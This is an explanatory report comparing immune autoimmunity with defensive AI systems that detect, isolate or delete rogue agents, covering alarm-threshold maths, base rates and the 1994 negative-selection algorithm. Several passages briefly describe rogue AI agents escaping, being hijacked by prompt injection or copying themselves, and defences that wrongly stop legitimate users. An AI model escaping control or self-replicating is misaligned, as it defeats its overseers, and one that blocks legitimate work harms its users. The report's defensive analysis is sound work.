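# Autoimmunity and the immune-system comparison for autonomous AI defence

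## What autoimmunity is and why defensive AI is compared to an immune system

Autoimmunity occurs when an animal's immune system attacks the animal's own healthy tissue. Immune cells recognise invaders by chemical shape, and some of the body's own molecules have shapes that trigger those cells. Computer scientists have borrowed ideas from the immune system since the 1990s, and several groups now propose defences modelled on it for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and carries out actions with software tools. Defensive AI here means an AI system that detects rogue agents or attackers and can block, isolate, suspend or delete them without a person approving each step. If such a system works like an immune system, it may also be prone to autoimmunity and harm the agents and people it is supposed to protect.

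### How a vertebrate immune system works

The body's outermost protection is physical. Skin keeps microbes out and its acidity slows their growth, mucus traps them, and coughing expels them. *Introduction to immunology and immune disorders* (Marshall, Upton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two lines of defence behind these barriers, the innate and the adaptive.

The innate system responds immediately or within hours. Its cells carry a limited set of receptors for structures that many microbes share, such as parts of bacterial cell walls. They also react to chemicals that damaged and dying cells release. Macrophages and neutrophils engulf and kill microbes. Other innate cells release cytokines, signalling proteins that draw more cells to the site and cause inflammation.

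The adaptive system is slower, taking hours to days to reach full strength, and far more specific. It consists of T cells, which mature in an organ called the thymus, and B cells, which come from the bone marrow. Each cell carries only one kind of receptor, which fits one chemical shape and others very similar to it. A molecule that a receptor can bind is called an antigen.

The antigens a body will meet are unpredictable, and its DNA has no room for a separate gene for every receptor. Market and Papavasiliou (2003) note in *V(D)J Recombination and the Evolution of the Adaptive Immune System* that such genes would take up the entire human genome. Each developing T or B cell instead assembles its receptor genes at random from a stock of DNA segments. Two proteins cut the DNA next to a few of these segments, and the cell's ordinary repair machinery joins them. This process is imprecise and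 adds or removes small bits of DNA at the joints, so two cells that picked the same segments can still end up with different receptors. One person can potentially make about 2 × 10¹² different receptors and antibodies, according to *IMGT® Nomenclature of Immunoglobulins (IG) or Antibodies and T Cell Receptors (TR)*.

T cells detect infections inside other cells from protein fragments on the cells' surfaces. Every cell with a nucleus uses molecules of the major histocompatibility complex (MHC) to display fragments of the proteins inside it, so a virus-infected cell displays pieces of viral protein. If a killer T cell's receptor fits one of these viral fragments, and other immune cells have already activated that T cell, it makes the infected cell destroy itself. Helper T cells instead release cytokines that direct the rest of the response. B cells bind antigens directly and then develop into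 cells that produce antibodies, free-floating proteins that stick to a microbe and mark it for destruction. When the infection ends, most of these T and B cells die, but a few remain as memory cells that respond faster the next time.

Random assembly of receptors lets the body detect a virus that no ancestor ever met, but it also guarantees that some receptors will fit the body's own proteins. The thymus destroys most of the T cells that carry these receptors, and other mechanisms restrain many of the rest, but some escape both. An activated killer T cell works the same way whether the fragment it binds came from a virus or from a healthy protein.

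### Autoimmune disease

Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease that affects the beta cells in the pancreas, which make insulin, the hormone that keeps blood sugar down. *Immune-evasive beta cells in type 1 diabetes* describes how, in people with certain genes, T cells that react to the body's own proteins escape deletion in the thymus and become active elsewhere, and immune cells then destroy the beta cells. Blood sugar rises, and over the years this can cause heart disease, stroke, nerve damage and kidney failure. Patients need insulin for life. *(TCRαβ+) Double-Negative T Cells in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* cites an estimate that about 9.0 million people worldwide had the disease in 2017.

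The first strong evidence that type 1 diabetes is autoimmune came from antibodies in patients' blood that bind to the insulin-making tissue. *Autoimmune Type 1 Diabetes*, a paper by a Spanish group, gives more weight to the later finding that drugs altering the immune response delay the onset of the disease. According to the paper, nobody yet knows what breaks tolerance, the immune system's learned or enforced restraint towards the body's own tissue. Many people with the risk genes never develop the disease.

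Estimates of how common autoimmune disease is vary considerably between studies. Conrad, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence, prevalence, and co-occurrence of autoimmune disorders over time and by age*, examined the health records of 22,009,375 people in the UK and found that 19 autoimmune disorders affected 10.2% of the population between 2000 and 2019 (13.1% of women, 7.4% of men). Abend, He and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States*, estimated that only 4.6% of the US population, or a little over 15 million people, had an autoimmune disease, even though they looked for 105 diseases.

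Part of the gap arises because Abend and colleagues counted a patient only after two diagnosis codes at least 30 days apart, since American doctors often enter a provisional diagnosis to justify a test. In the six diseases they checked, accepting a single code would have inflated the case count by 31% to 53%. Even a 53% increase across the whole count would raise 4.6% only to about 7%, so the choice of diseases must matter too. The American list left out conditions without clear evidence of an autoimmune cause, while Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that the autoimmune origin of some of their 19 is still debated. "One in ten" fairly summarises the British study but is probably near the top of the plausible range.

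### Three kinds of harm

People who compare immune systems with computer security often call any mistaken attack autoimmune or a false positive, meaning that the defence treated something harmless as a threat. In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, a comparison of the two fields by biologists and computer scientists, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues use "false positive" both for attacks on the body's own uninfected cells and for attacks on harmless substances from outside. It is useful to distinguish these two errors and to add a third category for harm that involves no mistaken identity.

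An autoimmune error is a defence's attack on part of the "self", meaning whatever it is there to protect. In biology the self is the body's own cells, and in computing it is the authorised users, programs and agents. Type 1 diabetes is a biological example. A computing example is a company's security system revoking the credentials of the company's own backup agent.

Pollen is foreign to the body but does no damage by itself. In people with hay fever, IgE antibodies sit on immune cells called mast cells, and when pollen binds to these antibodies, the cells release histamine and other irritants. The computing equivalent of an allergy is an attack on a harmless outsider, such as an online shop blocking the shopping agent that a customer has sent to buy something.

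Collateral damage is harm to the self caused by a response to a real threat. Biologists call this immunopathology, though some use that word for immune disorders in general. One of its main sources is the reactive oxygen and nitrogen compounds that microbe-eating cells produce during inflammation, according to *Effects of Endotoxin and Psychological Stress on Redox Physiology*, a study of greenfinches. *mSphere of Influence*, a commentary on autoantibodies in malaria, lists the patient's own immune response among the major causes of illness in malaria, HIV, tuberculosis and COVID-19. Schrom and colleagues give an example from computing, in which shutting down an infected machine may stop malware from spreading but also disrupt the routing of traffic across a wider network.

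A better detector would reduce autoimmune and allergic errors but not collateral damage, which results from acting on a correct detection. False-positive rates exclude collateral damage for the same reason. The errors also differ in who they harm. A company that cuts off its own backup agent finds out when the backups stop, while a shop that turns away a stranger's agent may never learn of the mistake.

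A single immune response can involve both collateral damage and an autoimmune attack. In malaria the infection is real, but some of the antibodies that appear during it bind to the patient's own cells and contribute to anaemia and kidney damage.

### What counts as defensive AI

In this report, a rogue agent is an AI agent acting outside the authority of anyone entitled to direct it. It may have escaped, drifted from its task, or come under an attacker's control. A legitimate agent acts within authority that a person or organisation validly gave it. These definitions depend on an agent's authority, but a defence mostly has only the agent's appearance and behaviour to judge by.

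The defensive AI that most people have encountered is run by companies that sell access to AI models. These companies use classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless, to check what users and agents send to the main model and what it sends back. The company can block a reply or suspend the account. Everyone with an account is an authorised user, so a wrongful suspension is an autoimmune error.

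Many websites try to tell automated visitors from human ones and block the automated ones. The CAPTCHA puzzle is a simple early example. These systems typically err by blocking harmless visitors, which is more like an allergy than an autoimmune reaction because the visitors come from outside. This mistake will presumably become more common as more people send AI agents to browse for them.

Inside an organisation's network, response agents investigate alerts, disconnect suspect machines, and revoke credentials (the passwords and keys that people and programs use to gain access). These agents can make autoimmune errors, and they can also cause collateral damage when they correctly isolate a compromised machine that other work depends on.

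Agents that would hunt rogue AI across networks remain a proposal. In a paper for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Vermeer considers a "hunter/killer" AI as a response to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. He finds it more targeted than measures that would also disrupt essential services, but speculative. He cautions that it might not work against a sophisticated opponent and could create new risks, including loss of control over the hunter. Such a program would act on machines whose owners never agreed to its presence, so its mistakes could affect far more systems than those of a response agent confined to one company's network.

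### How the comparison developed

In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji identifies a 1994 paper by the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, the immunologist Alan Perelson and colleagues as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The paper described a method for detecting altered files. In the same year, Jeffrey Kephart published a design for an immune system against computer viruses.

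Three years later, Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997) made the wider case in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*. They argued that nobody can prove a working computer secure, because security policies, programs and configurations all contain mistakes and people keep changing them. The body also makes mistakes, and its components are unreliable and short-lived, yet it keeps most people alive for more than 70 years. They proposed treating each running program as a cell and having "lymphocyte" programs, named after the body's T and B cells, patrol among them. A lymphocyte program could slow, suspend, kill or restart any program it found behaving abnormally. In a larger version, each computer was a cell, and lymphocyte machines could isolate, reboot or shut down a suspect computer.

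That is recognisably a response agent, and Somayaji and colleagues saw the danger of false alarms, which they described as autoimmune responses. They suggested preventing them as the thymus does, by discarding detectors that react to normal behaviour. They had already worked on a way to recognise abnormal programs, but left a method for this tolerance to future work. They also noted that the version with whole computers as cells required most machines to be interchangeable, so that the network could keep working if it lost some. An office with only one mail server may not be able to do without it.

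In a companion article, *Computer Immunology*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997) asked what "self" should mean in a machine and suggested candidates ranging from network traffic to a user's typing patterns. All of these change over time. A defence has to accept legitimate changes, such as new users, software and habits, while catching illegitimate ones. If a system had several layers of defence, they preferred missing an intrusion to raising a false alarm.

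Schrom and colleagues describe the successes of this research as decades old and call for a fresh attempt. One came from the policy side, when Nouri (2025) argued in *To defend against malicious AI*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that US policy relied too heavily on denying advanced chips to rivals and on the safeguards that AI companies build into their own models. He proposed adding "defensive AI", a digital immune system of models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it, and contain a threat "before humans even know something is wrong". Banks and email providers already run early versions against fraud and phishing. Nouri would extend the approach to power grids, disinformation, and laboratories that make DNA to order, where a model would halt production if it detected toxin genes or unusual combinations.

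His five recommendations cover research funding, testing and standards, wide deployment, a role for practitioners, and protecting the defensive models themselves from tampering. None deals with legitimate users whom the models stop by mistake, such as a vaccine researcher who may well have good reason to order an unusual combination of genes.

In 2026 researchers began applying the comparison to defences inside individual agents. In *Agent-Native Immune System*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to have good values does not protect it from someone who tampers with its memory or tools while it runs, and they propose a layered defence within the agent's own reasoning loop. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the innate immune system's receptors to filters for phrases typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent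 reads. It compares inflammation to a state of heightened alert that reduces throughput to increase security until the threat is gone. *AgentAntibody* (2026) focuses on memory and reports that, on three benchmarks and with four underlying models, injection attacks succeeded less often as the defence gained experience.

The "body" being defended differs between these proposals. In 1997 it was a computer or a network of mutually trusting computers, for Nouri it is a country's infrastructure, and for Shen and colleagues it is the goals, memory and tools of one agent. An agent that counts as self under one definition can therefore be foreign under another. Shen and colleagues list an "Autoimmunity Rate", the rate at which a defence intervenes when it should not, among the measures the field still has to develop. It is still unknown whether AI systems strong enough to stop rogue agents would also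 harm legitimate agents and users on a scale that matters, and whether engineers can build in restraints comparable to those that protect most people from autoimmune disease.

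## How the alarm threshold trades missed threats against false alarms

Most detectors produce a graded signal. A classifier that reads an AI agent's actions might score one session (one run of an agent on one task) at 0.2 and another at 0.9, and a T cell's receptor binds some protein fragments tightly and others loosely. Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which a computer defence attacks, whereas in animals natural selection has in effect set it. In practice the scores of rogue and legitimate agents overlap, because a legitimate agent that deletes thousands of old files at night looks much like a rogue one, so any threshold will cause some errors. Lowering the threshold catches more rogue agents but also stops more legitimate ones.

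### The rule for when to attack

The best threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Let p be the probability that a case is a threat, given everything the defence has observed about it. Let M be the cost of missing a threat and F the cost of attacking a harmless case. Leaving the case alone then costs pM on average, and attacking it costs (1 − p)F. Attacking is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to

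p > F / (F + M)

If missing a threat is as bad as attacking something harmless, the defence should attack only when a threat is more likely than not. If missing a threat is 99 times as bad, the defence should attack once the probability of a threat reaches 1%.

This derivation assumes that the defence stops every real threat it attacks. If it stops only a fraction e of them, the threshold rises to F / (F + eM), so a less effective defence should attack less often. Attacking a real threat can also cause collateral damage. M should therefore be the extra loss from missing a threat compared with catching it, which shrinks as the response gets more destructive.

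Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain why the body so often overreacts. Vomiting, coughing, fever and panic cost little compared with being poisoned, infected or eaten, so a well-adjusted body will produce them many times when nothing is wrong. His example is a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000, so it pays to flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. (Nesse divides the cost of fleeing by the cost of the attack, which looks like a different rule. He counts the 100 calories even when the lion is real, so M is 9,900 and the two formulas agree.)

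Nesse concludes that 99% of flights will be false alarms, but that figure applies only to noises that just reach the threshold of a 1% chance of a lion. Some noises will be much more likely to come from a lion, so the share of false alarms across all flights should be lower. This does not undermine Nesse's main point that frequent false alarms do not prove a threshold is wrong. Better information reduces false alarms without adding danger, because fewer harmless noises then reach the 1% threshold.

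### A million agent sessions

Suppose a hypothetical company hosts a million agent sessions, of which 10 are rogue. Its detector has a sensitivity of 99%, so it catches 9.9 of the 10 on average. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also stops about 1,000 legitimate sessions, and only about 1 in 100 of the sessions it stops is rogue. If the false-positive rate were 1%, it would stop about 10,000 legitimate sessions, and only about 1 in 1,000 of the stopped sessions would be rogue.

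The detector is very accurate on any single session, but most of the sessions it stops are legitimate because legitimate sessions outnumber rogue ones by about 100,000 to 1.

Now let a missed rogue session cost 10,000 times as much as a wrongful stop, so that M = 10,000F.

| Defence | Wrongful stops | Rogue sessions missed, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 100,000F |
| 0.1% false positives | about 1,000 | 0.1 | about 2,000F |
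| 1% false positives | about 10,000 | 0.1 | about 11,000F |

Even a defence whose alarms are false 99 times out of 100 causes a fiftieth of the harm of having no defence. The rule also permits stopping the sessions that the 0.1% detector flags, because they have about a 1 in 100 chance of being rogue and the rule permits a stop at any probability above 1 in 10,001.

A setting can be better than no defence and still be the wrong choice. In the table, the looser setting costs 9,000F more than the stricter one and catches no more rogue sessions, so choosing it would be a mistake. The looser setting would be the right choice if the stricter one caught only 80% of rogue sessions, because the company would then miss two of them and pay 21,000F in total instead of 11,000F. An operator has to know both error rates at each possible threshold, because a false-positive rate alone cannot show that a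 threshold is too low.

If M, the harm from a missed rogue session, is very large, the formula gives the odd result that a company should stop every session. With no detector, this happens once M exceeds 100,000F, because a random session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rogue. Sessions that pass the 0.1% detector have only about a 1 in 10 million chance of being rogue, so M would have to reach roughly 10 million F to justify stopping them all. Someone who believes that a rogue AI could kill a great many people may well put M that high. The disagreement is then entirely about the estimate of M, which the formula can't settle.

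Few operators have measured M and F in the same unit, but *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* (2026) does so for an automated production controller that isolates any of its own sensors whose readings look falsified. In one experiment, lowering the detector's threshold from 8.5 to 7 raised false alarms from about 1.5% to 5% of runs and detection of a falsified inventory reading from 29% to 53%.

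Isolating a healthy sensor raised costs by 1 to 4% in that experiment and by 5 to 13% in another, where each remaining sensor mattered more. Missing a falsified energy reading raised costs by 62 to 75% in the first experiment and by 33% in the second. By the rule above, the suspicion threshold for isolating the energy sensor should be about 6% or less in the first case and between 13% and 28% in the second. The right threshold for the same kind of attack can therefore differ severalfold between two installations, depending on how well each runs without the isolated sensor.

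### What the sum leaves out

The total cost in the table includes all harm, whoever bears it. A hosting company may bear the full harm of a rogue agent, through lost money and customers, but only a tenth of the harm that a wrongful stop does to a user. It will then act as if M were 100,000F when the true figure is 10,000F, and set its threshold ten times too low. A company whose rogue agents damage only outsiders has an incentive to set its threshold too high.

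Wrongful stops also fall unevenly on users. If 0.1% of sessions were wrongly stopped at random, a business that runs 1,000 sessions a day would have about one stopped each day, while an occasional user might never notice a problem. The stops are probably not random, though, because a detector that wrongly flags an unusual but legitimate way of working is likely to flag it again the next day.

The total harm also depends on more than the number of errors. *Invisible Smoke*, a study of the security of smoke detectors, describes how a false alarm can cause panic in a crowd or set off sprinklers that ruin electronic equipment, and how repeated false alarms teach people to ignore a real fire. The hundredth false alarm may therefore do far more harm than the first. Stopping 1,000 interdependent agents within a minute could cause an outage that spreads to other systems, whereas stopping 1,000 unrelated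 agents over a month is a nuisance. The harm from a missed threat can also grow if a rogue agent copies itself before anyone finds it.

### Axelsson and the ignored alarm

Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the base-rate fallacy to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is. If 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

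Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about 10 records. The chance that a given record belongs to an intrusion, P(I), is therefore 20 in a million. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

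where P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|not I) is the false-alarm rate. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. If detection falls to 70%, the figure drops only to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, it drops to about 2%, even with perfect detection. The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate in deciding whether to believe an alarm.

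He based the tolerable false-alarm rate on what a person could handle, assuming a single security officer who had other duties and had to check the alarms. He found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators have lost all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. To keep more than half the alarms real, his imaginary network needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000.

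Axelsson then looked at published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so on his network between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. A few detectors came close to his requirement, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The detectors in that evaluation worked from known patterns of attack, and their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them.

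Axelsson acknowledges that he assumed the base rates, and he treats all intrusions as one kind of event. He also says that proving that detectors cannot meet his standard would take as much work as proving that they can.

Axelsson's argument changes once a defence acts without a person's approval. No officer gets tired of a defensive AI's alarms, so a system whose alarms are 2% correct is no longer useless. But the officer also kept false alarms from hurting anyone. A hundred false alarms a day would take an officer some hours to check, whereas a system acting alone would wrongly act against something harmless 100 times a day. The harm from each false alarm, F, is therefore much larger for defensive AI than for the programs Axelsson considered, and the threshold should be higher.

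Later researchers have tried to reduce the problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should examine false positives as closely as true positives. That seems especially sensible when every false positive leads to action against somebody.

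### Where natural selection sets the threshold

Harmless arrivals greatly outnumber dangerous ones in the body too. Schrom and colleagues give the examples of food for the body and emails and software updates for computers, and they note that fighting harmless arrivals can do as much harm as admitting dangerous ones. They expect thresholds to vary from place to place. People would usually rather see some spam than lose a real message, while the managers of a server that holds secrets may accept delays for authorised users if that keeps everyone else out.

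They also sort defences into five layers: avoiding exposure, blocking entry, detecting what gets in, limiting the damage and counterattacking. More layers generally make a defence more sensitive, because each one is another chance to block an arrival, harmful or not. Suppose five independent filters each catch 60% of rogue sessions and wrongly stop 0.1% of legitimate ones. Together they catch 99% of the rogue sessions but also stop about 0.5% of the legitimate ones, or 5,000 in a million. If the filters tend to make the same mistakes, both figures will be lower. Requiring several detectors to agree makes a defence less sensitive, but Schrom and colleagues suggest that majority votes might reduce both missed threats and false alarms.

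Metcalf, Tate and Graham (2017), in *Demographically framing trade-offs between sensitivity and specificity illuminates selection on immunity*, modelled how evolution might set the threshold. They represented the molecular signatures of a host and its parasites as two overlapping distributions, and used the host's life history to predict which error should evolve to be more common. An animal that meets more parasites has a higher p for any suspicious molecule, so it should attack on weaker evidence.

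The effect of lifespan is harder to predict, because a long-lived animal has more years in which an autoimmune disease can harm it but also more years in which to catch infections. Downie, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history*, found that life history and the pattern of infection interact, so studying either factor alone can mislead. The rule that long-lived animals should be more cautious is therefore too simple.

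The threshold that evolution reaches does not minimise a patient's suffering. Natural selection favours lifetime reproduction and, as Schrom and colleagues point out, does not directly favour comfort or survival after the reproductive years. Evolution's version of F therefore leaves out much of the harm of autoimmune disease, and a company's version can likewise leave out the harm to users it wrongly stops.

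Natural selection also shapes immune defences in response to past infections, and future ones may differ. Schrom and colleagues, citing a 2022 review by Graham, Schrom and Metcalf, *The evolution of powerful yet perilous immune systems*, report that changes in the risk of infection often leave animals with the wrong amount of defence, and that mammals are prone to overproduce inflammatory cytokines, sometimes severely damaging their own tissue. Because nobody can predict the exact nature of the next attack, a catastrophic outcome is always possible.

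Rare but deadly infections seem to have a particularly strong influence on how much defence an animal evolves. Schrom and colleagues describe experiments with the roundworm *C. elegans* in which deadly infection made a burdensome defence worthwhile, but common, mild infection did not. In humans, vaccines, hygiene and other medical advances against infection have outpaced treatments for autoimmunity, so a missed infection may now be less dangerous, relative to a false alarm, than it was for most of human history. If so, people have inherited a threshold that is too low for current conditions.

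### Bacteria that cut their own DNA

If two defences are otherwise alike, the more effective one should therefore do more damage to its owner. Researchers have observed something close to this in bacteria.

Bacteria protect themselves against phages, the viruses that infect them, with pairs of enzymes called restriction-modification systems. One enzyme cuts DNA wherever it finds a certain short sequence. The other attaches a chemical tag to that sequence in the bacterium's own DNA, which prevents cutting. When a bacterium copies its DNA, the new sites are briefly untagged, and if the cutting enzyme happens to reach one first, the bacterium damages itself. *Molecular noise of innate immunity shapes bacteria-phage ecologies* also attributes the opposite error to chance. Sometimes the tagging enzyme marks all of a phage's sites before the cutting enzyme reaches any, and the phage escapes. The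 probability of escape is typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million.

Pleška, Qian and colleagues (2016), in *Bacterial autoimmunity due to a restriction-modification system*, measured the self-damage. They gave *Escherichia coli* one of two restriction-modification systems, EcoRI or EcoRV, along with a gene that makes the cell fluoresce when it responds to DNA damage. The response appeared in 0.57% of cells with neither system and 0.91% of cells with EcoRI. The EcoRI rate was 1.6 times the rate in cells carrying a version of EcoRI without a working cutting enzyme. EcoRV had no significant effect. When the researchers followed individual cells under a microscope, EcoRI made damage responses 1.7 times as frequent.

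EcoRI was also more likely to cut an invading phage at any given site, which made it the stronger defence. The *E. coli* genome contains only 599 EcoRI sites, compared with 1,888 EcoRV sites, so the number of targets cannot explain EcoRI's greater self-damage. EcoRI sites are about half as common as chance would predict. Bacteria may have lost them during evolution because the enzyme could cut there by mistake.

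Most of the affected cells repaired the damage and went on dividing normally. The researchers detected no slowing of growth in a rich medium, but bacteria carrying EcoRI were at a measurable disadvantage when food was scarce. Bacteria without *recA*, a gene essential for repairing DNA, took about 49 minutes to double in number with working EcoRI, compared with 46 minutes when the cutting enzyme was inactive. So F was small largely because the cells could undo the error. IST Austria's account of the study, *Where wood is chopped, splinters must fall* (2016), explains that the many unaffected cells make the few damaged ones easy to overlook.

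The harm from mistakes can still matter over time. According to *RecA-dependent or independent recombination of plasmid DNA generates a conflict*, bacteria can lose their defence genes when no phages are present. The threshold rule would predict this, since p is then close to zero while mistakes remain harmful.

Two enzyme systems are a small sample for concluding that stronger defences always do more harm to their owners, and the design of the system may matter too. In some systems the cutting and tagging enzymes form a single protein, so a cell cannot by chance end up with too much of one and too little of the other. *Biology of restriction-modification systems at the single-cell and population level* (Pleška, 2017), the doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, compares bacterial genomes and finds that bacteria with these systems avoid the target sequences less than bacteria with separate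 enzymes, which suggests that they cut themselves less often. Some of the self-damage in separate-enzyme systems like EcoRI may therefore come from an imbalance between the two enzymes, which a better design could reduce without weakening the defence.

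## Learning what is normal by deleting detectors that attack it

A defence can raise fewer false alarms at the same threshold if it discards the detectors that cause them. The body does this with T cells, whose receptors are assembled at random. In the thymus, it exposes young T cells to samples of its own proteins and kills the cells that react strongly. Immunologists call this negative selection. Computer scientists turned it into an algorithm in 1994, and a 2026 proposal for protecting AI agents includes a version of it.

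### How the thymus tests T cells

A young T cell in the thymus has to pass two tests. First, its receptor must bind the MHC molecules that display protein fragments. A cell whose receptor can't do this would be useless, and it dies. Second, the receptor must not bind too strongly to the fragments of the body's own proteins it meets there. According to *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection*, 75–80% of cells fail the first test, and 5% or fewer pass both. Many studies estimate that 20–50% of the cells that reach the second test survive it, though one estimate is as high as 90%.

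The second test needs samples of proteins from the whole body, but many proteins occur in only one tissue. Insulin, for example, comes from the pancreas, and thymus cells don't need it. A gene called AIRE largely solves this problem. Miller, Waterfield and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aire in Autoimmunity* that AIRE makes certain thymus cells produce a wide array of proteins otherwise found only in particular parts of the body. Some of these thymus cells go on to imitate whole cell types, including skin and gut cells.

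People who inherit two defective copies of AIRE usually develop autoimmune polyglandular syndrome type 1 (APS-1) in childhood. Their immune systems typically attack the adrenal glands and the parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium, and often several other organs. *Clinical, genetic, and immunologic features of APS-1 patients from the Middle East* gives an estimate of one case per 90,000 to 200,000 people. *Dominant-negative heterozygous mutations in AIRE confer diverse autoimmune phenotypes* describes a milder, later-starting disease in people whose AIRE works only partly, so a poorer display of the body's own proteins seems to lead to more autoimmunity.

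APS-1 can also damage the immune system itself. Many patients make antibodies against their own cytokines. Miller and colleagues report that this leaves patients open to viral infections, including severe COVID-19, and may partly explain their persistent yeast infections.

APS-1 is strong evidence that the thymus has to display the body's proteins, but weaker evidence that deletion is what prevents the disease. AIRE also helps the thymus produce regulatory T cells, which suppress other T cells, so patients lose its help with both deletion and the production of these cells.

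### Self-reactive T cells in healthy people

Immunologists long believed that the thymus deleted nearly all self-reactive T cells. Much of the evidence came from mice engineered so that most of their T cells carried the same self-reactive receptor. Huge numbers of those cells died in the thymus.

In *Clonal Deletion Prunes, but does not Eliminate Self-Specific αβ CD8+ T Lymphocytes* (2015), Yu, Jiang and colleagues looked for such cells in the blood of healthy people. They made fluorescent copies of an MHC molecule holding one chosen protein fragment. These copies stick to killer T cells whose receptors fit that fragment. Cells that recognised the donors' own proteins were about as common as cells that recognised viruses the donors had never caught. Most counts were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million killer T cells.

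Those counts compare different fragments, so they can't show what share of self-reactive cells the thymus had deleted. To estimate that share, the researchers used a fragment of a protein encoded on the Y chromosome, which is self in men and foreign in women. T cells that recognised it made up about 1 in 200,000 killer T cells in nine men and 1 in 68,000 in seven women. About a third of these cells had therefore escaped deletion in the men, leaving an average man with roughly a million.

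The researchers excluded an eighth woman from the average. She had recently given birth to a son, and her count was 1 in 350, presumably because her T cells had been exposed to the protein during pregnancy and multiplied. They did not have complete pregnancy histories for the other seven. If some of those women had also carried sons, the normal female count would be lower than 1 in 68,000, and more than a third of the cells would have escaped deletion in men.

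Sixteen people and one protein fragment are a small basis for a general figure, but other research also finds incomplete deletion. *CD4+ T Cell Tolerance to Tissue-Restricted Self Antigens*, by Legoux, Lim and colleagues, reports that helper T cells that recognise a set of proteins from particular tissues "were not deleted at all". *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* mentions a proposal that up to 4% of killer T cells outside the thymus are self-specific.

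The self-specific T cells that survive deletion are hard to activate. When Yu and colleagues gave T cells their matching fragment and a stimulating antibody, the cells specific for foreign fragments multiplied and the self-specific ones did not. A stronger stimulus overcame this resistance. Cells grown this way from men killed male target cells about as efficiently as cells from women did. Healthy people therefore carry many T cells that could attack them, and they depend on restraints that act after T cells leave the thymus.

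Yu and colleagues suggest that evolution has kept deletion incomplete because thorough deletion would leave "holes", fragments that no remaining T cell can recognise. Viruses could then evolve to display only those fragments. To look for holes, the researchers took a fragment of the hepatitis C virus and replaced one of its amino acids with each of the alternatives. In most blood samples they found T cells for all 20 versions. These included T cells for a version that an earlier study had proposed was a hole, probably because the cells had failed to multiply in that study's test.

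*Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* (Sodi, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that there is little direct evidence of holes caused by deletion. One theoretical argument is that a T cell spends a limited time in the thymus and meets cells that each display a different selection of proteins, so it may test only 1–5% of the body's protein fragments.

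Such patchy deletion might still be enough if T cells attack only in groups, a possibility Sodi and colleagues discuss as quorum sensing. If a response needs a minimum number of matching cells, removing two-thirds of them could prevent it entirely.

### The 1994 algorithm

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes an algorithm that copies the deletion, makes it complete and omits the later restraints. During training, the algorithm discards every detector that matches any part of the self. Afterwards, any match raises an alarm.

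The program first cuts the file it protects into strings of equal length, called the self. It then generates random strings of the same length as candidate detectors, discards any that match a self string, and keeps the rest. Once it has enough detectors, it regularly compares them with the file's current contents. No detector matched the original file, so a match means something has changed. The program can't detect deleted strings, and a match doesn't show whether the file or the detector has changed.

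Two long strings are almost never identical, so the algorithm uses the looser r-contiguous rule, under which two strings match if they have the same symbols in at least r consecutive positions. Suppose the file is 1011 0111 0011 0000 and r is 2. The candidate 1000 agrees with 0000 in the last three positions, so the program discards it. The candidate 1101 does not agree with any self string in two consecutive positions, so it becomes a detector. If someone later changes 0000 to 0100, the detector agrees with the new string in the second and third positions and raises an alarm.

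How much work this takes depends on P, the probability that two random strings match. For strings of l symbols from an alphabet of m symbols,

P ≈ m⁻ʳ × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

A run of r agreements starts at the first position with probability m⁻ʳ. It can also start at any of the l − r later positions, but it counts as a new run only if it follows a disagreement, which has probability (m − 1)/m. Adding these cases gives the formula, which is approximate because one pair of strings can contain two separate runs.

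If the program has d detectors, they all miss a random change with probability q = (1 − P)ᵈ. To reach a chosen miss rate q, it needs about

d = −ln q / P

detectors. A candidate survives comparison with s self strings with probability (1 − P)ˢ, so the program has to generate about

c = d / (1 − P)ˢ

candidates.

For strings of 32 bits, r = 8, and a miss rate of 10%, P is about 13/256, or 5.1%, and d is about 45. With 64 self strings, 1 candidate in 28 survives, so the program needs about 1,270 candidates. With 128 self strings, 1 in 789 survives, and it needs about 35,800. Forrest and colleagues used the exact value of P, 5.02%, and rounded up to 46 detectors, so their predictions are slightly lower. They ran each case 1,000 times.

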